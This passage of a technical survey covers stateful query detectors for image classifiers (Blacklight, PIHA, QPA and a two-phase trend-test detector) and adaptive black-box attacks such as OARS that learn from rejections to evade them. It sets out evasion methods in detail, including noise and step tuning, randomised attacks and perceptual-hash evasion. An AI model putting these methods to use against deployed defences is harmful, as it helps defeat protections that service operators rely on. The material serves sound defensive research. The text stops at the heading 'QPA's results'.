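On both collections, accuracy collapsed where the expected number of matches dropped below 25. Blacklight's main NES tests used the noise in the top row. On ImageNet, accuracy recovered to 50% at the widest noise, probably because the classifier's score curves too much over that distance for NES to estimate a good direction.

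A defender could respond by loosening the threshold so that less similar queries count as collisions. When Feng and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes needed for a collision to about 15, NES at the best of three fixed noise levels left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 66%. The change hardly helped on ImageNet, where accuracy still fell to 31%.

The length of the steps may explain the difference. Each NES step moves every value by 0.01 of the range, which gives each value about a 5% chance of changing bins. About 18 of the 50 hashes stay the same with CIFAR-10's windows of 20 values, but only about 4 do with ImageNet's windows of 50. At the raised threshold, a step on CIFAR-10 therefore tends to collide with the previous point, however much noise the attacker uses to estimate the gradient.

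An attacker who learns from rejections can take longer steps. Feng and colleagues next let the attacker adjust both the noise and the step length in response to rejections, and tried this version on the pictures for which the attack with fixed noise had failed. Accuracy fell to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet.

### How OARS works

In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing random candidates from a distribution and discarding those that fail a test. In OARS, the candidates are the attacker's possible next queries, and a candidate fails if the service rejects it. The "oracle" in the name is the detector, because the attacker can query it but can't see how it works.

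Let $p_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distribution from which an attack draws its next query $q$ when it has reached picture $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how far the query tends to lie from $x$. In NES, it is the standard deviation of the noise. The collision rate at a given spread is

$$c(\lambda)=P_{q\sim p_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,q\text{ collides}\,\right].$$

In the first stage, adaptation, the attacker estimates $c(\lambda)$ by sending a few queries at different spreads and counting the rejections. The attacker uses a binary search like the one described earlier to find roughly the smallest spread at which few queries collide, since a wider spread makes the answers less informative.

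The second stage is resampling. When the service rejects a query during the attack, the attacker draws others from the same distribution until the service answers one. If draws collide independently at rate $c$, an answer takes $1/(1-c)$ queries on average. To collect 50 answers, the attacker needs about 53 queries at a collision rate of 5%, 100 at 50%, and 5,000 at 99%. The attacker can therefore tolerate some collisions and doesn't have to widen the spread until they disappear.

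The two stages apply to each of the three operations in a query-based attack:

- To estimate a gradient, the attacker widens the noise until few of the noisy copies collide, and replaces those that still do.
- To take a step, the attacker looks for a step length that puts the new point far enough from earlier queries. If the service rejects the point anyway, the attacker tries a different one.
- To locate the boundary, the attacker has to end the binary search early, since each halving brings the queries closer together. This gives a less exact position on the boundary.

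Attacks that don't use gradients need their own versions. For Square Attack, Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who recolours several squares at once, choosing the number of squares that leads to the fewest detections. The Boundary Attack already has a rule that lengthens its random moves when too many of them leave the picture misclassified. In the first version of their study, Feng and colleagues counted rejected queries as misclassified, so this rule also lengthened the moves when many queries were rejected. If all the moves towards the original picture collided, the attacker skipped that part of the round.

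The attacker doesn't have to know which detector the service uses. For each collection of pictures, Feng and colleagues chose one range of spreads to search and used it against every detector. Choosing each range took about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes.

### Success rates

The main experiments covered SD, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA, with pictures from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ and a collection of industrial malware. Each test used 100 samples and allowed up to 100,000 queries for each. Against SD, the attackers only had to change accounts. Blacklight and PIHA are a better test of OARS because each has a shared store, so extra accounts don't help. With both stages, the attacks had these success rates:

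| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet | PIHA, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Square | 93% | 84% | 96% | 99% | 87% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 50% | 77% | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| QEBA | 98% | 50% | 93% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 93% | 98% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
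| Boundary | 98% | 38% | 73% | 90% | 46% | 70% |

None of the unmodified attacks succeeded against Blacklight, and only some NES and Square attacks succeeded against PIHA. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests of Blacklight on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and no success rate changed by more than four percentage points.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which introduces a later detector, contains the same 36 success rates. These most likely come from the earlier study rather than from new tests, because the paper's tests used a higher threshold for PIHA, which should have changed at least some of PIHA's 18 rates. The results on handwritten digits are new. With twice the usual perturbation budget, five of the OARS attacks succeeded against Blacklight between 55% and 87% of the time, but NES succeeded only 2% of the time, possibly because it searched a range of noise that doesn't suit digits.

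The same paper compares OARS with attackers who disguise their queries but learn nothing from rejections. These attackers rotated, shifted and zoomed each picture by small random amounts. Averaged over all attacks and collections, they succeeded 8% of the time against each detector, while OARS succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

Random edits worked better than OARS in one case. On CelebA-HQ, the Boundary Attack got past Blacklight 96% of the time with random edits and 73% of the time with OARS. Feng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having the attacker tune the size of the edits the same way it tunes the noise.

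A defender may not notice an OARS attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* records one NES attack using OARS on ImageNet in which Blacklight answered 97.4% of the 3,075 queries and rejected about 80. Blacklight had detected almost every query from ordinary NES. PIHA rejected about 38 of 2,839 queries in the OARS attack. On the busy service in the earlier example, 80 more rejections would be hard to notice among the day's 20,000 false alarms.

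### Persistence and leaked information

The unmodified attackers stopped at their first collision. Attackers who used OARS continued, so part of their success might come from persistence rather than from learning about spacing. To separate the two causes, Feng and colleagues also tested resampling alone, in which the attacker replaces rejected queries but keeps the attack's usual spread.

NES depended on the leaked information. On CIFAR-10, its success rate against Blacklight was 0% unmodified, 0% with resampling alone and 99% with both stages. The approximate formula predicts that resampling alone will fail, because at the usual noise a replacement is almost certain to collide too. The attacker can keep drawing replacements without ever getting enough answers to estimate a gradient.

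Resampling alone raised SurFree's success rate from 0% to 79%. Most of its queries are already far apart, because the attacker explores random directions and tries widely spaced points along each arc. *Query Provenance Analysis* tested unmodified attacks and found that Blacklight detected 7% of SurFree's queries on CIFAR-10 and 97% of NES's. If about 7% of the queries collide, the attacker needs few extra queries to replace them.

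Blacklight's designers had also let their SurFree attackers continue after rejections, and all of them failed. But those attackers had to reach a randomly chosen class, which took thousands of queries on ImageNet, nearly all of which Blacklight detected. Feng and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success, and their successful SurFree attacks on CIFAR-10 took about 150 queries. Continuing after rejections is enough for a short, easy attack whose queries are widely spaced, but a targeted attack needs many more queries close together.

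The zero result for unmodified SurFree is therefore a poor measure of Blacklight's protection, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the first rejection. The increase from 0% to 99% for NES is much stronger evidence that leaked information matters, because resampling alone did not improve the attack.

The attacker learns part of the curve $c(\lambda)$, the rate at which its own kind of query collides at different spreads. This doesn't reveal the feature extractor, because two detectors that compare pictures in completely different ways could have the same collision rate for Gaussian noise. The attacker also couldn't use the curve to predict whether a rotated picture would collide. The University of Michigan, which offers the method of Feng and colleagues as a tool for testing defences, makes the broader claim that it infers "memory thresholds and similarity detection parameters". But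 an OARS attacker never recovers Blacklight's window length, bin width or required number of matches, and doesn't need them.

The curve is useful only if the collision rate falls while the answers are still informative. AdvQDet, a later detector that compares learned features, kept the rate too high for this. In a test by Ali and colleagues, it flagged all but the first three of 700 queries in the OARS version of Square Attack. The attacker therefore had almost nothing to adapt to, and the attack never succeeded.

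### Weaker results on ImageNet and in an outside test

The three lowest success rates against Blacklight are all for hard-label attacks on ImageNet: 38% for Boundary and 50% each for HopSkipJump and QEBA. Even given the small samples, these rates are clearly below the 82% to 98% that the same attacks reached on CIFAR-10.

A likelier explanation for the difference is that attacks on ImageNet are longer, not that avoiding collisions there takes more noise. Blacklight uses longer windows on ImageNet, so less noise is enough. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, HopSkipJump without a defence took 1,246 queries on CIFAR-10 and 13,237 on ImageNet. A longer search leaves more stored pictures to avoid and more chances to get stuck. Even without a defence, the Boundary Attack is slow on ImageNet, and it sometimes failed there in the targeted tests by Blacklight's designers.

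Length can't be the whole explanation, since HopSkipJump succeeded 91% of the time against PIHA on ImageNet. Whether an attack still succeeds with the wider spacing depends on the combination of attack, detector and pictures. A defender gains little when one attack fails, though, because the attacker can choose another. With soft labels, NES succeeded every time against Blacklight on ImageNet, and with hard labels SurFree succeeded 93% of the time.

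Lee and colleagues ran their own test of OARS against Blacklight in 2026, using 20 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and a limit of 50,000 queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded 35% of the time and Boundary 55%. With so few pictures, these rates are compatible with the original study's 50% and 38%. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded, compared with 82% and 98% in the original study, a difference too large to be due to chance.

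In Lee and colleagues' test, the attackers found amounts of noise that avoided detection, so the first stage worked and the problem must have come in the search that followed. Their attacks were also unusually slow. Even without a defence, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries, more than in either collection in *Query Provenance Analysis*. A smaller perturbation budget or a less efficient version of the attack would explain both the slowness and the failures, because wide spacing does more harm to a search that needs finer adjustments. The result suggests that OARS depends more on the details of the underlying attack than the original table implies.

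### The cost of an attack

The table shows the average number of queries in a successful attack on Blacklight, from Feng and colleagues' larger test, and the cost at the Google price used earlier. For comparison, it also shows the number of queries the same researchers needed against SD. The SD figures are close to those for an undefended classifier, apart from the roughly 50 queries for the two-account test.

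| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success against Blacklight | Queries against Blacklight | Cost against Blacklight | Queries against SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96% | 1,585 | $2.38 | 861 |
| Square | 93% | 206 | $0.31 | 67 |
| HopSkipJump | 86% | 1,573 | $2.36 | 1,063 |
| QEBA | 97% | 1,324 | $1.99 | 948 |
| SurFree | 83% | 149 | $0.22 | 146 |
| Boundary | 99% | 2,819 | $4.23 | 680 |

Excluding the 50 test queries, four of the attacks needed between 1.5 and 2 times as many queries against Blacklight as against SD. Boundary needed about 4.5 times as many, and Square about 12 times as many, though that was still only 206 queries.

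These averages leave out failed attacks, which can be much longer. An attempt that uses all 100,000 queries costs $150. If every failed HopSkipJump attack did so, the total cost would be about $27 per success. An attacker who gives up sooner would pay much less, but might abandon a few attacks that would have succeeded.

Blacklight's designers estimated that HopSkipJump would take three years, assuming that the attacker could avoid collisions only by waiting for the store to be emptied. An attacker who learns how different the queries must be to avoid collisions doesn't have to wait, and at Google's rate limit can send all 1,573 queries in less than a minute.

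### Attempts to repair the detectors

Feng and colleagues also tested several changes that a defender might make. The simplest is to raise the threshold so that fewer matching hashes are needed to flag a query. Requiring only about 15 matches more than quadrupled Blacklight's false alarms, but the success rate of OARS stayed above 63%. The defender can't lower the requirement much further, because in the first version of the study, requiring about 5 matches caused so many false alarms that the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped sharply.

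Changing Blacklight's windows and bins didn't stop the attacks either. By the approximate formula, an average noisy copy is right at the default threshold when the noise, on the 0-to-255 scale, is about

$$s\approx 0.87\,\frac{q}{w},$$

where $q$ is the bin width and $w$ the window length. Doubling the bin width or halving the window length doubles the noise that the attacker needs, but both changes also make ordinary pictures more likely to share hashes. The trade-off is the same as with the threshold, and an OARS attacker finds the new amount of noise automatically. Small differences between the settings that Feng and colleagues tried are hard to interpret, because QEBA's success rate against the default settings was 86% in this test and 98% in the main one.

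A defender can also replace Blacklight's hashes with other features. In the first version of the study, Feng and colleagues tried PHash, a widely used perceptual hash, and features from a neural network that they had trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They converted the network's outputs to hashes so that the store would stay fast to search. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after attacks that adapted to rejections, all with the raised threshold:

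| Features | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, NES | CIFAR-10, Boundary | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, NES | ImageNet, Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight's hashes | 91.6% | 10% | 0% | 78.1% | 8% | 30% |
| Learned features | 91.7% | 11% | 12% | 77.7% | 44% | 55% |
| PHash | 91.7% | 6% | 14% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

PHash offered no real improvement, and two other perceptual hashes did about as badly. In the final version, Feng and colleagues also tried Facebook's PDQ hash, but it did not solve the problem either.

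The learned features did much better on ImageNet. NES succeeded on about 43% of the pictures the classifier would otherwise have got right, and Boundary on about 29%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was only about half a percentage point lower than with Blacklight's usual set-up. The network may be better at recognising what stays the same in a large picture when noise alters all its values. An attacker who succeeds on 43% of pictures is still a serious threat, but the learned features were the most promising repair and the only one whose protection didn't largely disappear once the attacker adapted.

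Another option is to run two detectors together and reject a query if either one flags it. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA in this combination on CIFAR-10. The attackers treated the pair as a single detector and made no other changes:

| Attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both together | Queries against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% | 1,627 |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% | 205 |
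| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% | 3,159 |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% | 2,078 |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% | 137 |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% | 2,821 |

The average success rate against PIHA and Blacklight together was 81%, compared with 85% against PIHA alone. Adding Blacklight helped so little because an attacker who spaces queries widely enough for PIHA has usually spaced them widely enough for Blacklight too. A second detector would help more if it caught changes that the first one misses, so that no single adjustment got past both. But a combination also rejects every ordinary query that either detector would reject, so its false-positive rate is at least as high as that of the worse one.

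The defender could also stop showing the attacker which queries collide. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, point out that OARS needs visible rejections, which a stateful defence doesn't have to provide. They still got past Blacklight without using that signal. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning, a method of improving decisions by trial and reward, to tune the attack's settings together with disguises such as rotating or shifting the picture. An attacker can thus learn from the attack's progress, since a setting that leads to many useless answers will slow the search.

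### Text

Blacklight's designers had also reported good protection for text classifiers. Feng and colleagues confirmed this for the TextFooler attack, which deletes one word at a time to find which words most affect the classifier's output, then tries replacing those words with synonyms. Successive queries are nearly identical, so Blacklight detects them easily. In a test on 100 film reviews, Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

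To adapt this attack to sentences, Feng and colleagues measured spread by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The attacker adds or removes words and spaces until a query is a chosen distance from the current text, and adjusts that distance according to the rejections. The attack succeeded 78% of the time and altered an average of 20% of the words.

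The principle also applies to text, but the result is weaker than those for pictures. A picture with a small perturbation looks the same to a person, whereas a 200-word review with 40 altered words may read very differently. Feng and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave reducing the number of altered words to later work.

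## Attacks built from the published design, and secret randomness as a reply

An OARS attacker learns from rejections how far apart queries must be. Blacklight's algorithm and recommended settings are public, so an attacker can also use them to work out what the detector will miss. Lee and colleagues did this in 2026 and got past Blacklight with little probing. They also proposed a detector that adds secret randomness to the comparison of queries and looks for trends in the classifier's probabilities.

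### The intended distance and its cheap substitute

Lee and colleagues argue that most detectors rest on a notion of similarity that would take too long to compute for every pair of queries, so the detector computes something cheaper. They define the intended distance between pictures $x$ and $y$ as

$$D(x,y)=\min_{x'\in S_x,\;y'\in S_y} d(x',y'),$$

where $S_x$ is the set of all windows of a fixed size in $x$, and $d$ is an ordinary distance such as the straight-line one. Two pictures are close if some part of one resembles some part of the other, even if that part has moved. The cheap substitute $\tilde D$ takes the minimum over a few randomly chosen windows from each picture.

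A pair of pictures is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-adversarial example on the metric if

$$D(x,x')\leq\epsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\tilde D(x,x')\geq\delta.$$

This applies the idea of an adversarial example to the detector instead of the classifier. The pictures are similar by the intended measure but different by the substitute. With a good substitute, pairs with a large gap $\delta-\epsilon$ are hard to find.

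Lee and colleagues prove that the substitute's average approaches the intended distance as the number of sampled windows grows. In the proof, they consider only whether one picture's sample includes one of the closest windows, but both samples have to include their half of a matching pair. If Blacklight drew 50 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,053 windows independently for each query, two identical pictures would share only 0.8 sampled windows on average. Blacklight avoids this by keeping the highest hashes, which selects the same windows from identical pictures.

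Blacklight's main weakness is that it hashes whole windows. Suppose one value in a window of 20 changes by 30 on the 0-to-255 scale. The old and new windows are 30 apart in straight-line distance, whereas two windows of random values are typically about 466 apart. But if the changed value falls in another bin, the two hashes are as different as those of unrelated windows, even though the other 19 values are unchanged.

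The intended distance is also flawed, because it is zero for any two photographs that both contain a strip of pure white as long as the window. A detector that computed it exactly would therefore flag many ordinary pictures. Blacklight is less likely to do this because it requires more than half of the hashes to match.

### Evasion with little probing

Lee and colleagues got the Boundary Attack past Blacklight, which was running at its recommended settings with a random salt, by making scattered changes to each query. The changes were large enough to remain after rounding and frequent enough to alter almost every window. The attacker has to know the bin width and the window length, but can estimate both by trial and error if the service has changed them.

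Li and colleagues wrote that an attacker can't significantly alter a picture's fingerprint without significantly altering the picture. In their test of a similar attack, the changes accumulated until they exceeded the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues' attacker avoids this buildup by making new random changes for each query and accepting a small risk of collision.

The evidence for this evasion is thin. Lee and colleagues show a single finished picture, which is enough to show that the attack can work, but they give no success rate or number of queries. They also don't report trying it on their own detector.

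Researchers have also used public algorithms to attack the perceptual hashes that companies use or have proposed for finding illegal images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) describes attacks on pHash and Facebook's PDQ that use knowledge of the algorithm to evade detection while changing the picture as little as possible. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports that minor changes are enough to evade Apple's NeuralHash if the attacker can compute gradients, which is possible because the model is on the user's device. These attackers can compute the hash of any picture, whereas a Blacklight attacker never sees a fingerprint.

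### Random rounding and a test for trends

The first phase of Lee and colleagues' detector compares windows much as Blacklight does, but with bins 80 steps wide instead of 50 and with what they call salted randomised quantisation. It replaces each pixel value $x_i$ by

$$\left\lfloor\frac{(x_i+s)\bmod N}{q}\right\rfloor+B_i,$$

where $s$ is a secret salt, $N$ is the largest possible value and $q$ is the bin width. $B_i$ is 1 with probability $(x_i \bmod q)/(qw)$ and 0 otherwise, where $w$ is the window length. A value near the top of its bin therefore sometimes moves up to the next one.

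According to the paper, the salt is a random number between 0 and 1. Pixel values are whole numbers, and adding less than 1 to a pixel value never moves it into another bin, so this salt has no effect. Lee and colleagues may have used a wider range in their experiments.

The random rounding has an effect, but it also reduces the number of matches the detector finds. If the detector draws new values of $B_i$ for each query, a window from an identical picture comes out the same only about 37% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the detector compares 45 windows, so a single stored copy would give about 17 matches, well short of the threshold of 33. The detector would have to add up matches with many stored copies. On ImageNet, where it compares 75 windows and the threshold is only 7, the reduction matters much less.

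Once the first phase has found at least 15 similar queries, the second phase examines the classifier's probabilities for them. It takes the class predicted for the first query, lists that class's probability for every query in order, and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for serial correlation. For $n$ queries, the test statistic is

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between the list and the same list shifted by $k$ places, and $h$ is the largest shift. The detector flags the sequence if chance would produce so large a $Q$ less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and a single shift, this takes a correlation stronger than about 0.53 in either direction. The defender can run the test even if customers see only hard labels.

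The test assumes that attackers choose each query based on earlier answers, which makes the probability of the original class drift, and that the probabilities for similar camera frames fluctuate at random. Neither assumption always holds. An NES attacker chooses all 50 noisy copies for a gradient estimate before seeing any of the answers, so the probabilities for those copies may not show a trend. Camera footage can show a trend when it gets dark or a car drives slowly past.

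### Detection and false alarms

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks: Boundary, HopSkipJump, Square, SimBA (a simple soft-label attack) and a variant of HopSkipJump that works on a picture's frequencies. For each, they took the first 50 queries of 20 attacks and inserted them, in their original order, into a shuffled mix of 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. These are the averages over the five attacks:

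| Detector | True positives, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The definitions printed with these results can't be right. They make the true-positive rate the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, and the false-positive rate the share that don't. Those two shares would add up to 100%, but the reported rates are 97% and 31%. The usual definitions, the share of attack queries that are flagged and the share of ordinary queries that are flagged, fit better. If Blacklight flagged all the camera stills and no other ordinary pictures, it would flag 2,000 of the 7,000 ordinary pictures, or 29%, which is close to the 31% in the table.

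On that reading, the two-phase detector's 6% on ImageNet means 420 false alarms for 1,000 attack queries. Lee and colleagues attribute them to ordinary pictures with similar backgrounds. At the same rate, a service with 10 million ordinary queries a day would get 600,000 false alarms, compared with the 20,000 calculated earlier for Blacklight on varied pictures.

Shuffling the stills also helped the detector by removing any trend in the footage. In a second test, Lee and colleagues used successive stills. On each collection, the detector caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of the other 300 sequences, of which 100 consisted of stills, 100 of slightly noisy copies of one picture, and 100 of unrelated pictures.

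The second phase is probably not the only reason for these zeros. In tuning, it flagged 2% of harmless sequences. If all 200 sequences of stills and noisy copies had reached it, the chance of no false alarms would have been only about 2%, so the first phase probably kept many of them from reaching the second. The accuracy gap with Blacklight is also smaller than the paper reports. It gives default Blacklight's accuracy as 26% and 28%, but its own counts give 51% and 53%. The lower figures leave out the 100 attacks that Blacklight caught.

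The sequences came from the start of each attack, where a trend may be easiest to see. HopSkipJump, for instance, begins with a binary search between two images of different classes, and the probabilities change a lot during that search. The detector needed up to about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack, and an efficient attack may be over by then.

### The test against OARS

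Lee and colleagues' OARS test of Blacklight, described earlier, also covered the first phase of their own detector. Neither HopSkipJump nor Boundary ever succeeded against it. The table shows the noise that the attackers settled on, as standard deviations on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Attack | Blacklight | First phase, ordinary rounding | First phase, random rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
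| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 4.7 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 4.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The first phase forced attackers to use about twice as much noise as Blacklight did, but random rounding lowered the amount slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector sometimes treating similar queries as different, which makes the attacker underestimate the noise needed. That may be true, but the attacks also failed every time with ordinary rounding, so the test provides no evidence that the randomness helped. The wider bins are a more likely cause of the failures.

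With only 20 pictures for each attack on each collection, a success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The limit of 50,000 queries was also tight. The Boundary Attack took 30,000 to 35,000 queries without a defence, so it counted as a failure if the detector made it need more than about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. In the original OARS tests on CIFAR-10, Blacklight made the attack need more than four times as many queries, so many of those successes would have counted as failures under a limit this tight.

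The choice of attacks matters too. When Feng and colleagues tested the six OARS attacks against Blacklight on ImageNet, HopSkipJump and Boundary were among the least successful. On CIFAR-10, the noise that got past Lee and colleagues' first phase is about 0.03 of the pixel range, and NES still worked at 0.05 in Feng and colleagues' experiments with fixed noise on that dataset. NES is therefore the obvious attack to try, though it might not succeed, because the attacker would also need longer steps to get past the new detector.

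Both attacks also failed against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although they had usually succeeded in the original study, so they are a poor test of another detector here. Besides the possible reasons given earlier, the failures may be due to the different classifier, which was 85% accurate instead of 92%, or to the attackers using more noise than necessary. At 4.0 steps, an average noisy copy has only about 13 matching hashes by the approximate formula, and Blacklight tolerates 25. The query limit is an unlikely cause, because the original successes took about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average.

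Lee and colleagues say that OARS produced adversarial examples, but only with a lot of noise. This is consistent with the zeros in their results only if they counted only examples within a perturbation budget. The evaluation favoured the attackers in one respect, because they saw the first phase's verdict on their queries. A service with both phases would react only to sequences that fail both tests. But no attacker tried to avoid the second phase. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defence can be measured reliably only against a properly adaptive attacker, and by that standard the trend test has not yet been reliably measured.

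### Attacks with randomness built in

In OARS, attackers add noise to avoid collisions and pay for it in accuracy. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, made noise part of the goal. Their attacker looks for a centre $x'$ such that random pictures around it fool the classifier with at least a set probability $p$:

$$P_{x_{adv}\sim\varphi(x')}\left[f(x_{adv})\neq y\right]\geq p,$$

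where $\varphi$ is the noise distribution, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the correct class. To test a centre, the attacker sends 50 noisy copies and counts the errors. If 10 copies fool the classifier, the true probability is at least 11% with 95% confidence. The attacker then moves the centre towards the original picture for as long as the guarantee holds. After that, the attacker can draw any number of new examples without further queries.

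The default guarantee is only 10%, so nine out of ten new examples may fail. Hong and colleagues also tested a 90% guarantee, but with noise of 0.25 of the pixel range, five times the usual budget.

At the default noise of 0.025, Blacklight detected none of the queries on ImageNet, although it caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of 24 other set-ups. The approximate formula predicts this failure, because two copies with so much independent noise share almost no hashes. With help from a separate pretrained network, the attack took 148 queries on average and cut the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4%. Without that help, it took 603 queries and cut accuracy to 0%. The average changes to the images correspond to a root-mean-square of about 0.035 with the network and 0.085 without it. The second value is well over the limit of 0.05 that Blacklight's designers set for hard-label attacks.

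Lee and colleagues dismiss this attack because they think existing detectors would probably flag its repeated, similar queries, but Hong and colleagues' measurements contradict this for Blacklight. A service could look for the noise itself. Hong and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it caught 99% of pictures with noise of 0.5 but fewer than 1% of those with noise of 0.025.

Other attackers work with a picture's frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. Lee and colleagues cite one such method, frequency mixup, as a way around Blacklight. In their test, however, default Blacklight detected 87% of frequency mixup's queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, compared with 100% and 98% for ordinary HopSkipJump.

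Frequencies are more useful for reducing the number of queries an attack needs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which uses the picture's frequency statistics to choose a starting pattern of brighter and darker patches without making any queries. The attacker then flips whole patches and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. On one ImageNet classifier, DPAttack succeeded 55% of the time within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier method.

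Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack against Blacklight on 200 pictures, with a limit of 100 queries, and counted any collision as a failure. Blacklight detected 78% and 76.5% of the attacks, and 22% and 24.5% succeeded. When the attackers added Gaussian noise to the pattern, Blacklight detected none, and the success rates rose to 41% and 43%. Most attempts still failed, mainly because of the query limit. Even on the same classifier without a defence, the two versions succeeded only 44.5% and 48% of the time within 100 queries.

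The noise did little harm to DPAttack because the attack depends on large patterns rather than tiny differences between near-copies. By the earlier calculation, noise of about 0.0034 brings an average ImageNet copy down to Blacklight's threshold, and this is only a fifteenth of the perturbation budget.

In a direct comparison on another ImageNet classifier, DPAttack and the 603-query version of Hong and colleagues' attack both succeeded every time without detection, with root-mean-square changes of about 0.081 and 0.085. DPAttack took 16 queries on average, and half of its attacks took 9 or fewer. Lee and colleagues' second phase can't examine a sequence that short because it needs 15 similar queries.

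### What secret values can protect

Blacklight's salts do little against changes that evade detection with almost any salt. If a rejection uses up only one query, an attacker can redraw a random change until one is accepted, as in OARS. The salts therefore protect the classifier only if nearly all such changes collide, whatever kind the attacker tries, or if the accepted ones make the classifier's answers useless to the attacker.

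Secret randomness can also become less effective as an attacker learns from the answers. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) studies randomly chosen hash functions that tend to give similar strings of bits the same value. If a system that uses these functions to search stored strings misses a close match with probability $\delta$, an attacker who guesses at random needs on the order of $1/\delta$ queries to find a miss, but one who chooses each query based on earlier answers can find a miss much faster if one of the stored strings is somewhat isolated from the rest. The proof doesn't apply directly to Blacklight, whose designers rejected this kind of hash as too insensitive to small differences.

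Blacklight replaces its hash salt whenever it empties its store of query fingerprints, which limits what an attacker can learn about the salt. But a change to a query that evades detection under almost any salt will probably evade it under the next one too.

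## Tests of detectors redesigned to withstand adaptive attacks

OARS gets past Blacklight and PIHA because both judge a query only by its distance from individual stored queries. Several later detectors use other evidence, such as how many queries are linked together or how each query differs from the one before. They stopped nearly all OARS attacks in their designers' tests. But OARS is a method for beating a fixed threshold, so these results are weak evidence that the detectors would stop attacks better suited to them.

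### Linking queries into graphs

QPA, the detector described in *Query Provenance Analysis*, connects queries into graphs and judges each graph as a whole. When a new query arrives, QPA adds it as a node and draws an edge to the most similar stored query, weighted by their similarity. Similarity is the share of hashes that two pictures have in common. The designers used PIHA's hashes for colour pictures and Blacklight's for handwritten digits.

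QPA leaves a new query unconnected if its similarity to the closest stored query is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers load the store with about 1,000 ordinary pictures and take the 90th percentile of the similarities among them. In one of their tests, 84% of ordinary queries had no links. Attack queries, by contrast, form a large connected graph, because the noisy copies used to estimate each gradient cluster around one picture, and each step of the attack starts a new cluster linked to the previous one.

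QPA gives each connected graph $G$ an anomaly score, the sum of its edge weights $w_e$:

$$\text{PAS}(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e.$$

Suppose an attacker spaces 40 queries so that each shares only half of its hashes with its closest match. PIHA would flag none of them at the setting used in these tests, which requires 80% of hashes to match. The graph of these queries has 39 edges of weight 0.5, which sum to a score of 19.5. Two ordinary photographs that share 60% of their hashes score 0.6. If the score were the average weight instead of the sum, the two photographs would rank as more suspicious than the attack.

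To find unusually high scores, QPA applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. It computes

$$G_{test}=\frac{Y_{max}-\bar Y}{s},$$

where $Y_{max}$ is the highest score, $\bar Y$ the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. The highest score counts as an outlier if $G_{test}$ exceeds a critical value (the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round). QPA repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

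A graph neural network, which classifies graphs by their structure, then checks the outliers. QPA's graphs have edge weights but no node features, so the designers convert each one into a line graph, in which every edge becomes a node and two nodes are joined if the original edges shared a node. They trained a separate network for each image collection, using five sequences from each attack. QPA classifies only graphs with more than 15 nodes, since smaller ones have too little structure. It rejects queries that belong to a graph it has classified as an attack.

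The neural network is essential. When the designers removed it in tests with HopSkipJump, false positives rose from almost zero to 5.3%. When they instead removed the minimum similarity required for an edge, false positives rose to 1.3%, the share of attack queries detected fell to 56% on three datasets, and detection failed completely on ImageNet.

### QPA's results

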